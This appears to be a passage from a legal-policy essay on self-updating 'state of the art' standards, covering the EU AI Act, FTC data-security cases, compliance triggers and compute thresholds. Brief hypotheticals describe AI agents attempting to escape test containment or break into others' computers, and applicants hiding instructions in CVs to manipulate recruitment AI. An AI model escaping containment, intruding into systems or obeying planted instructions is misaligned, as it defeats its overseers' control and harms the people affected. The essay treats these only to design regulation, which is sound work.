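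Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985) that such duties get existing equipment installed but give firms little reason to invent anything better. A company that finds a way to cut pollution further may only be giving the regulator a reason to demand it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. A 1960 California law was part of the background. It made exhaust controls compulsory on new cars once the state had approved two devices, so car makers had little reason to offer one.

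The best reply to the criticism is what happened next. In 1964 California approved four devices made by independent suppliers, who wanted to sell them. The car makers then announced that they could meet the requirement with their own technology, a year earlier than they had previously said was possible. Regulators can also measure a chimney's emissions without relying on the owner to report them. And a company that is already cleaner than its competitors may welcome a stricter limit, because only its competitors will have to spend money to meet it.

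Another criticism is that these duties lock industry into one solution. In 1979 the EPA required new coal-fired power stations to remove 70% to 90% of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise have released, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. In practice they had to install scrubbers, which wash the gas out of the smoke. In a 2003 study comparing patents with scrubber performance, the economist David Popp found that inventions made before 1990 had made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. In 1990 Congress introduced tradable pollution permits, which rewarded every extra ton removed, and inventions made after that did improve removal.

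Formally, most of these rules set an emission limit and let each plant choose how to meet it, as their defenders point out. But the safest way to get a permit is often to buy the equipment the regulator had in mind when it chose the limit. Popp's finding is good evidence that firms stop improving once they meet a fixed limit.

Regulators cannot easily encourage firms both to improve and to disclose their improvements. If they tighten a limit whenever a firm does better, firms have more reason to hide their improvements, but if they rarely revise it, firms have no reason to go beyond it. Congress told the EPA to review its rules on toxic pollutants at least every eight years, a period that would span many generations of AI models.

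### Security software on the ladder

The online pharmacy's security duty under Article 32 of the GDPR also refers to the state of the art. *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*, from the German IT security association TeleTrusT, notes that legislators have not turned the term into specific technical standards. BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, considers it impossible to describe the state of the art conclusively for every case because the necessary measures differ. TeleTrusT defines it as the best performance available on the market for achieving the law's security aims (quoted in a presentation from LSZ, 2025).

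Schmitz argues that the Kalkar ladder works for EU law and for any field of technology. She quotes TeleTrusT's account of how a security measure moves down the ladder. The measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when someone brings it to market, and joins the generally accepted rules as its use spreads. Eventually practitioners stop recognising it, and nobody should use it any more.

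The AI service that tests and installs updates for the online pharmacy could have moved down the ladder within a year:

| Date | What exists | Highest rung that requires considering it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A research group has a working prototype | State of science and technology only |
| March 2026 | One company sells the service, and few pharmacies use it | State of the art |
| October 2026 | Most pharmacies use it and find it reliable | Generally accepted rules |

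A law that referred to generally accepted rules would not affect the pharmacy until about October. Under Article 32, the pharmacy has to consider the service from March, although it does not necessarily have to buy it. Schmitz explains that the state of the art is objective, so a small pharmacy's limited budget does not change it. But cost and risk are separate factors under Article 32, so a high price can justify choosing something less advanced. Unlike the British test, Article 32 does not require the cost to be grossly disproportionate.

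In 2019 hackers took data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, much as the Coal Board had to prove gross disproportion. The pharmacy should therefore record which services it considered in March 2026, what they cost and why it turned them down.

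### Two meanings under the AI Act

Under Article 8 of the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet the Act's safety requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The phrase seems to combine the lowest rung of the ladder, general acknowledgment, with the one above it, state of the art.

The same phrase appears in EU law on medical devices, which gives the best clue to its meaning. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, defines the state of the art as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which is not necessarily the most advanced solution. It adds that this is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. If courts read the AI Act in the same way, the maker of a system that ranks job applicants has to adopt a bias test that careful developers have come to accept, but not one that a university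 published last month.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, uses "state of the art" differently. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. The chapter's glossary describes best practice as the methods these developers accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It places the state of the art beyond that, at the forefront of research, governance and technology.

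Signatories to the Code promise to adopt a state-of-the-art framework for managing systemic risk and to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. A developer that only copies its competitors would therefore fall short if researchers had published a clearly better evaluation that it could run. This is close to the most demanding standard, although the Code does not expect developers to use methods that nobody can yet carry out.

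It makes sense to demand more from these developers because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas thousands may make recruitment software. Common practice in recruitment software therefore reflects a good deal of independent experience. If common practice were the measure for frontier models, each developer could lower the requirement for all by doing less, without conspiring as the car makers allegedly did.

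The Code may also discourage developers from revealing improvements. According to its preamble, if a signatory achieves equal or better safety by a more efficient method, others should recognise this as advancing the state of the art and consider adopting it. A developer with a better way to monitor its agents might not disclose it, for fear of having to use it on every model. The American experience suggests that independent evaluators and companies that sell safety tools would help, because they gain when others adopt their methods. They can help only if developers give them enough access to the models.

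### How harmonised standards hold the requirement still

EU law can temporarily give an open phrase a definite meaning. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write technical standards for a piece of legislation, checks the results, and cites those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one of these harmonised standards is presumed under Article 40 to comply with the requirements the standard covers. It can show compliance in another way, but then it must work out for itself what the law requires.

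Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, describe this as a division of labour in which legislators specify the result, and technical experts fill in the methods and are supposed to update the standards when the state of the art changes. Between updates, anyone who follows the standard faces a requirement nearly as fixed as a speed limit.

A standard for recruitment software might list fifty kinds of hidden instruction that applicants could put in a CV, and require developers to test for all of them. If applicants invented another thirty the following year, a developer that had tested for the original fifty would still have the presumption in its favour. But the authorities can produce evidence against the presumption, and under Article 82 they can order a company to deal with a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

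Some requirements cannot be expressed as a number. Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and anyone with a laboratory can check it. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". A standard could specify who should make that judgment, whom they should consult and which dangers they must consider. Pouget and colleagues doubt that it could give a figure for acceptable risk, because the Act covers such varied systems and the field has so little experience. A company that follows such a standard will know which steps to take, but its experts will still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

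The process is also slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for high-risk AI by 30 April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Volunteer experts write the standards and must reach consensus before a draft can move on. National bodies then comment and vote. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may drop material that is too controversial, so the final standard may not cover everything the Commission asked for.

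In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards available by the end of 2026, and released a first draft, on quality management, for comment. A finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it, so the first citations will probably come in 2027 or later.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment. Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. If the standards are late again, Article 41 lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" instead.

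The people who write a standard also influence how much the law demands. Critics told the Commission that large technology companies dominate standards committees because they can afford to send staff. Schmitz similarly worries that German industry associations drafting security standards for their own sectors want approval for what their members already do, which may fall short of the state of the art. Public funding for independent experts would reduce the problem and might also speed up the work.

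### When even the best is not good enough

Suppose five companies test AI agents in closed environments. The best company's containment stops 95% of escape attempts, and the others' stops between 60% and 90%. If the state of the art means the best performance on the market, the best company complies by definition, and the others can comply by copying it. But a company with 95% containment whose agents made 1,000 escape attempts a year would still have 50 escapes.

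Comparing developers with one another cannot show that all of them are inadequate, so the law also needs another measure. The AI Act has one for high-risk systems in Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 8 says to take the state of the art into account, which is more naturally read as determining which precautions a provider must take, while acceptability determines whether it may sell the system after taking them. A provider could argue instead that a risk must be acceptable if nobody knows how to reduce it further, but this would make the word "acceptable" almost pointless.

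The Code of Practice takes the same approach to models with systemic risk. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could pass by setting a weak test.

British safety policy sets an upper limit of this kind on risk. HSE's general framework treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. Below those levels, the employer must still do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Similar figures would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because nobody can yet measure the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe nearly as confidently as engineers can measure the risks of forklift trucks.

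HSE's guide has a procedure for new technologies that have no established good practice. The employer first follows existing good practice as far as it fits, then asks what else could reduce the risk. The presumption is that it will take any such measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. A company testing AI agents may have no proven way to keep them from trying to leave the test environment, but it can still cut off their internet access, run fewer tests, use a less capable model or wait. A search for the best available technology can miss these options because none of them is a new device.

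A developer could fairly object that waiting is always possible and always reduces the risk, so a regulator could use the words "state of the art" to ban anything. In *Kalkar*, the judges held that the basic decision to permit nuclear energy belonged to parliament. By the same reasoning, a legislature that wants developers to stop when no adequate safeguard exists should say so explicitly, as the Atomic Energy Act did by making the licence depend on the necessary precautions.

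Until a legislature does that, much depends on who has the burden of proof. If an injured person must show that a better method existed, ignorance about other methods protects the developer. If the developer must show that it could reasonably have done no more, as British employers must, that ignorance counts against it, which gives it a good reason to pay for research into what else it could do.

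## Telling people when the requirement has changed

A firm that must prove it did enough has to know how much was enough at the time. Under a self-updating standard, usually nobody tells it, and it can break the law by changing nothing. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that LabMD, an American cancer-testing laboratory, had computers whose operating systems the vendor no longer supported. A computer can lose that support without anyone touching it, and is then unlikely to get fixes for newly discovered flaws.

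Vendors announce when their support will end, but nobody announced when, in 2026, monthly updates stopped being enough for the online pharmacy. If a regulator fined it that October, the owner could fairly ask when she should have started updating more often. Her customers could answer that nobody warned them either, and that she was better placed than they were to notice the change.

### Fair notice in two data security cases

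Under the US Constitution, the government may not punish people under a law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits. Criminal laws must give the most notice. A civil law regulating business violates this rule only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all. Companies are entitled to more notice when a court defers to an agency's interpretation of the law, a standard courts call "ascertainable certainty".

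Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair" business practices. A practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. No regulation listed the security measures that section 5 required of a hotel company, and Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case for lack of notice.

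In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go ahead, holding that poor data security can be an unfair practice and that Wyndham had fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. Wyndham had weakened its own argument by insisting that the FTC had never issued an interpretation that deserved deference. The judges reasoned that they were therefore applying the statute itself, so Wyndham could not demand ascertainable certainty about what it required. Companies could tell from the statute that they had to weigh costs against benefits, even if some cases would be borderline. The judges added that a 2007 FTC guidebook had advised against many of the practices in the complaint, and that Wyndham should have known it was at risk after the second break-in.

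The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. It also left open how much notice the company would need if a court later deferred to the FTC's interpretation. That question matters less since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what ambiguous statutes mean. A bigger limit on applying the case to AI is that the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points and had left factory-set passwords in place, not that its security had merely become outdated. A company whose security was sound two years ago could more plausibly say that it did not know the law now required more.

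LabMD's case concerned an order as well as the statute. A file-sharing program on the computer of LabMD's billing manager exposed the personal details of 9,300 people. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up and maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The order would last at least 20 years, although the laboratory had already stopped operating.

The Eleventh Circuit struck the order down in June 2018. The court imagined a hearing at which the FTC complains that LabMD's programme lacks a measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. Nothing in the order shows which expert is right, so a judge could not find a violation. If the judge required x anyway, the FTC could later ask for y and then z, and the court would end up managing the business. The penalty for disobeying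 an FTC order was then up to $41,484 a day, or about $15 million for a year.

The court decided only that the FTC could not enforce this order. It assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security had been negligent and therefore unfair. It did not rule on whether LabMD had fair notice before the order.

The two decisions are compatible. A statute may require reasonable security of every company, but an order that threatens one company with daily penalties must specify what that company has to do. This division is sensible because a regulator that has investigated a company for years should be able to be specific. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. Ropes & Gray's *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015) notes that Wyndham's settlement included no monetary relief. So a company often first learns exactly what the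 law requires of it from an order.

But a specific order goes out of date. *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), a note by the law firm Debevoise, pointed out that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had wording like LabMD's, so companies might challenge those too. The FTC responded by combining the two approaches. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) describes orders that still require a comprehensive programme but also name particular safeguards, such as yearly staff training, encryption and a system for installing updates. If a court again refuses to enforce the open-ended part, the FTC can still enforce the list, but the list will protect people less and less over 20 years.

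### Guidance with a date on it

A regulator can give notice by publishing what it will expect and from what date. The Australian practice notes on document review did something like this for litigants. In the pharmacy's case, a data protection authority could announce on 1 October 2026 that from 30 December it will normally treat monthly updates as inadequate for shops that hold health data. The pharmacy would then have 90 days to change and would know that its competitors had the same deadline.

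*FTC's Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection* (2016), a law review note, describes the dispute over the FTC's practice of developing the law case by case. Supporters say this lets the agency adapt to new technology, while critics say that without formal rules companies do not get the notice the Constitution requires. Guidance marked with its issue date partly answers the criticism, and an agency can issue it much faster than a formal rule.

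Guidance fails if nobody reads it or if nobody withdraws it once it is out of date. The Third Circuit doubted that it was fair to expect businesses in 2008 to study the FTC's complaints against other companies, and the FTC could not name an occasion when it had told them to. A shop that carefully follows guidance from 2007 may believe it is complying when it is nearly two decades behind. Regulators can reduce this risk by printing an expiry date on the first page, but a court may still require more than the guidance does.

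### Regular reviews and time to adjust

A duty to reassess requires the firm to check at set intervals whether its measures are still enough and to record the answer. The EU's data protection board only recommends this for anonymous data, but FTC orders can require it. For example, Wyndham agreed to yearly audits. Under the FTC's newer orders, the agency must approve the outside assessors who review a company's security, and must decide every two years whether to re-approve them, according to Ballard Spahr's *FTC announces improvements to orders in data security cases*.

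If the requirement is equally likely to change at any time of year, a firm that reviews its security once a year will be behind for six months on average. If it reviews every quarter, the average falls to about six weeks. A pharmacy that reviewed its security each January would not consider the AI update service until January 2027, ten months after the service came on the market.

An event can also trigger a review. Mayer Brown's *US Federal Trade Commission and Wyndham Worldwide Settle Closely Watched Cybersecurity Action* (2015) explains that an assessor had to certify that any "significant change" in Wyndham's security practices had not taken it out of compliance. Another large breach would also require an assessment. Neither condition would trigger a review of a company that changed nothing while attackers' tools improved. For AI, better triggers would be the end of a vendor's support,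 a warning from the national cybersecurity agency, or a published test in which an AI system defeats the kind of protection the firm uses.

Reviews fail when they turn into form-filling. The record of a review can also count against a firm that does not follow it up, as with Equifax's 48-hour order.

A grace period gives people time to comply after a requirement changes. Legislators usually set its length, and it needs a definite starting date, such as the publication of a revised technical standard. A silent change has no such date, because nobody can say on which day enough pharmacies had adopted the update service. The grace period therefore cannot start until an authority declares the change. Until people comply, the risk stays with those the new requirement should protect. A year may be reasonable for rebuilding a factory, but it is a long time to leave a known security flaw open when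 attackers can exploit it within days.

### Ohio's safe harbour

A safe harbour is a defined course of conduct that the law treats as complying with a wider standard, or as a defence under it. Ohio created one for data security in 2018. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business a defence to claims that its unreasonable security led to a data breach. The business must prove that it had a written security programme, complied with it, and reasonably conformed to the current version of a listed framework, such as the cybersecurity framework from the US standards agency NIST. When NIST publishes a revision, the business has a year to conform.

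The arrangement depends on NIST keeping the framework current. NIST published version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 on 26 February 2024. An Ohio business could therefore rely on version 1.1 until February 2025, when that version was almost seven years old. If the framework falls behind the threats, the business keeps its defence and the people whose data it loses may get nothing.

However, Ohio's law also contains a self-updating standard. The "scale and scope" of the programme must take account of the "cost and availability of tools to improve information security", and the programme must protect against "any anticipated threats". Someone suing in 2026 could argue that a business without a cheap AI monitoring tool no longer qualifies for the safe harbour, even if it follows the latest framework. The business could reply that these words concern how large and elaborate a programme must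 be, and do not let a court require individual new tools. The business's reading fits "scale and scope" better, but "any anticipated threats" supports the claimant. If the claimant is right, the safe harbour is fairer to victims but much less predictable.

A business that qualifies has a defence only against tort claims such as negligence, not against claims under a contract or another statute, according to *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Ohio's law therefore would not stop the FTC from suing under section 5. *Client Alert*, from the Ohio law firm Vorys, warns that frameworks like NIST's have no standard certification process, so conformity may be hard to prove. ZwillGen, another law firm, asks why a business would choose a demanding framework from the list when an easier one gives the same defence.

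Wyndham's settlement avoided the problem of proof. The FTC said Wyndham would count as complying with the order's main security provision if it obtained the required certifications, unless it had misled the auditor. A certificate is easier to produce in court than evidence of reasonable conformity, though its value depends on the standard the auditor applies.

Legislators can stop a safe harbour from protecting outdated practices by letting it expire. For example, the defence could lapse two years after a framework's latest revision unless a regulator confirms that the framework is still adequate. Legislators could also deny the defence to a business that ignored an official warning about a specific danger.

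### Regulations that wait until AI can do the paperwork

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) describes an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature passes a regulation now but the regulation would apply only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable cost. The two lawyers generally disagree about how much to regulate AI. They offer the trigger as a bargain between people who fear premature regulation and people who fear that regulation will never come, since it delays the rules but commits the legislature to them.

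Their example is a law against the unauthorised export of certain AI models that would make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. Testing a model for this relies heavily on human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that there is an automated test that has false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, costs no more than $10,000 per model, is available to every company on fair terms, and produces a summary that people can check.

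O'Keefe and Frazier argue that this also limits the danger of regulating too late, because AI that cannot yet automate compliance is probably less dangerous than AI that can. They restrict the argument to risks that grow with general ability. It is weaker for narrow skills, since a model might become good at designing pathogens before anyone builds a reliable test for that skill. They accept that dangerous abilities could arrive before automated compliance does, and that someone could misuse the automated test to train a more dangerous model.

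The 1% limit is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, with no misses. Nobody has 300 such models, and building them would be reckless. A trigger works better when testers can safely make their own examples.

Suppose section 4 of an imaginary act requires companies to review their AI agents' activity logs every day for break-ins to other people's computers. Testers can plant simulated break-ins in as many logs as they like. The trigger could read:

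1. Section 4 takes effect 90 days after the national standards institute certifies tools from at least two unrelated suppliers, or on 1 January 2029, whichever comes first.
2. The institute must certify a tool if, on logs that its supplier has not seen, it misses no more than 4 of 1,000 planted break-ins and wrongly flags no more than 10 of 10,000 harmless logs. A company with 50 employees must also be able to use it for $10,000 a year or less, including the staff time spent checking alerts.
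3. The institute must decide within 60 days of a supplier's request. If no supplier applies, it must choose and test tools itself every six months. It must publish its results and reasons.
4. Anyone whom section 4 would bind or protect may ask a court to order an overdue decision or review a published one.
5. A certificate covers one version of a tool and lasts 12 months.

The limit is 4 misses in 1,000 rather than 10, so that a tool that misses 1% of break-ins would pass by luck only about 3% of the time. Staff time counts because false alarms can cost more than the software. If a company has 1,000 logs a day and the tool wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to check ten false alarms a day. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, checking them costs about $18,000 a year. The stricter limit in the clause cuts this to about $1,800.

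The fixed date in the first paragraph deals with a weakness in the original example. Nothing in that example forces the Secretary to decide, so a government opposed to regulation could delay for years, as O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) admit in a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* But a fixed date also weakens the promise of cheap compliance, because companies will have to pay people to read the logs if no tool is good enough by 2029. A legislature that thinks an expensive duty is worse than a late one should leave the date out.

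### How far compliance costs can fall

A trigger is unnecessary if compliance will soon cost almost nothing. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) argues that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He means the work of interpreting a law, keeping up with changes, assessing risks and writing reports, but not the cost of changing a product or giving up a practice. Much of the EU AI Act, for example, requires documentation, summaries of data and instructions for users, and Ohm argues that AI can already do at least part of each of these tasks.

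O'Keefe and Frazier agree that costs will fall but expect larger costs to remain, and they also count the cost of redesigning a product. They cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, which is $134,000 a year for a firm with a $10 million payroll. If AI did nine tenths of this work at a tenth of the price, the total would fall to about $25,000, with more than half of that going to the tenth that people still did.

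Both accept that some work will stay with people. Ohm mentions review by a board or committee and public consultation, as well as the cost of running the AI agents. O'Keefe and Frazier add human testers, physical security and compulsory waiting periods. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, faster paperwork does not shorten the wait.

Some people doubt that AI is reliable enough for this work. Ohm replies that if they are right, AI plainly needs more regulation. That may be so, but companies would then have to pay people to do the compliance work, and the objection about cost would apply again.

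He also concedes that ambiguous regulations will be hard to automate, which limits his argument for self-updating standards. Article 32 of the GDPR, for example, does not specify how often a pharmacy must update its servers in December 2026, so an AI system cannot find the answer just by reading it. The system can instead monitor the facts the answer depends on, such as newly disclosed flaws, the price of security services and what competitors say they do. The pharmacy could then review its position every week instead of every January. But once this monitoring is cheap, a court may expect firms to do it, and an owner who missed a change will have less of an excuse.

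### Does an announced trigger end the silence?

Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, argues that laws with triggers announced in advance would give AI laboratories legal clarity, because they would know how their duties will change. The sample clause gives companies a public decision, reasons and normally 90 days' notice. It also creates new disputes, because suppliers will want their tools certified, while companies that dislike section 4 will argue that the planted break-ins were too easy to spot. Opposing experts will argue these disputes, as in the hearing the Eleventh Circuit imagined.

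This is still a better dispute, because it takes place in public before anyone owes a penalty and the result applies to every company. The judge can also compare test results with a number, which the order against LabMD did not provide. These advantages depend on choosing something measurable. One of Skladany's suggestions is to restrict children's access to AI if it turns out to harm them as social media has. Researchers could argue for years about whether that condition was met, so the law would give little notice of when it would apply.

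A trigger marks only the start of a duty. If the law required companies to use a certified tool, a supplier could update the tool to flag conduct the previous version had allowed, and the requirement would again change without notice. Each certification under the clause therefore covers only one version of the tool.

A trigger also does not suspend negligence law. Suppose a good monitoring tool goes on sale in March, a company's unmonitored agent damages a hospital's computers in June, and the institute certifies the tool in September. Section 4 does not yet apply in June, but under *Hooper* the hospital can argue that a careful company would already have bought the tool. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a statute could treat proper use of an approved system as conclusive evidence of reasonable care. This would protect companies that use the tool after September, but not a company that was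 still waiting for the certificate in June. To protect that company too, the legislature would have to postpone liability for negligence until the trigger takes effect, and the hospital would then bear the loss.

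## Setting a fixed limit and keeping it current

A trigger can settle when a duty begins, but legislators must also decide which AI models the duty covers. Several frontier AI laws do this by setting a fixed limit, called a compute threshold, and applying legal duties to models trained with more calculations than that. Checking a model against the limit takes only arithmetic. But legislators are worried about how dangerous a model might be, and the number of calculations is only an indirect sign of that.

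### Counting the calculations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

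The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. The table applies the formula to two models from Meta and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Calculation | Operations | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
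| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those 37 billion count when estimating its training compute. Using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

A regulator can check the result against hardware use. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours to train. If each chip did 3.8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11% more than the formula gives. A developer can also do the calculation before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives this as one reason policymakers like compute thresholds.

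Deciding which calculations to include is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computation used to produce synthetic data, meaning training text written by another AI model. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which were written by a 405-billion-parameter model. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so producing the synthetic text took 2 × 405 billion × 5 trillion, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Including those operations raises the total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to just over 10²⁵, which puts the model above the EU threshold.

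The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally include such work. SB 53's definition, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) but does not mention synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask how to treat failed and restarted training runs, and models that keep learning after release. Each question has a workable answer, but two states could easily choose different ones, and a developer near the limit would prefer whichever answer gave it a lower total.

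The laws also attach different consequences to passing the limit. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, 10²⁶ operations was provisionally the only test for general-purpose models. The order set a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In the EU, passing 10²⁵ only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer can try to show that the model does not present systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as one that does.

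### A fixed number drifts both ways

Unlike a speed limit of 55 mph, a limit of 10²⁵ operations changes in meaning from one decade to the next, because the computing power developers can afford and the amount a given capability requires both change quickly.

As companies spend more and chips improve, more models exceed the limit. Only a handful had done so when the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, but more than 30 had by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be over 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 over 10²⁶. Most of them will be far behind the best models at that time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep". It spreads a regulator's few technical experts over more and more models, most of which need little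 attention.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than 10²⁵ about 27 months later. Under the study's uncertainty range of five to 14 months per halving, that drop would take between 17 months and nearly four years.

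This is already happening at the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (BackslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's December disclosure that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably less. According to the post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that the statement concerns "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may well have used more.

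A Claude model trained with compute below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, even if it was among the best in the world when it was released. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, because some duties apply to the company. A developer whose models were all efficient enough to stay below the threshold would not be covered.

Developers can also improve a model without a much larger training run. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make o1 reason before answering, and the model did better the longer it reasoned. A threshold based on training computation does not count this reasoning, which happens when someone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller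 version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

Broader measures also show the change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. This doesn't prove that those models caused it, but it is consistent with what o1 could do.

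A threshold can therefore cover a mediocre model whose developer wasted computing power and miss a better model that was trained efficiently. Changing the number cannot solve this, because raising it exempts more of the efficient models and lowering it covers more of the harmless ones.

### What happened to export limits on computers

The United States has tried before to keep a fixed limit on computing up to date. In the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as Russia and China, which might use them to design nuclear weapons. From 1991, officials rated computers by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

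From January 1996, civilian buyers in these countries could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Some sellers paid too little attention to who was buying, and that autumn it emerged that Silicon Graphics had sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, and requiring officials to check on each machine after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS limit, but only after giving Congress 180 days' notice.

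Desktop computers exceeded the rule's limit within two years. In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, which exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. President Clinton had announced a new limit of 6,500 in July, but the 180 days had not yet passed. Apple used the delay in its marketing, running an advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and boasting that the government classed it as a weapon.

Meanwhile the licensing limit for civilian buyers rose five times in two and a half years:

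| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over the whole period the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months. The government kept raising it, but late and in jumps. While it waited, American companies had to fill in forms to sell ordinary office machines, and officials who could have been watching weapons laboratories had to inspect those machines instead. Congress later cut the notice period to 60 days.

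The government kept the measure much longer than any of the numerical limits. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective. One reason was that a buyer could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into a powerful one. The formula also overstated how well ordinary processors performed on demanding scientific work. But the government did not replace the measure until 2006. The new one, adjusted peak performance, gives processors designed for scientific work three times the weight of ordinary ones. The government has repeatedly raised its limit too, nearly fortyfold by 2018.

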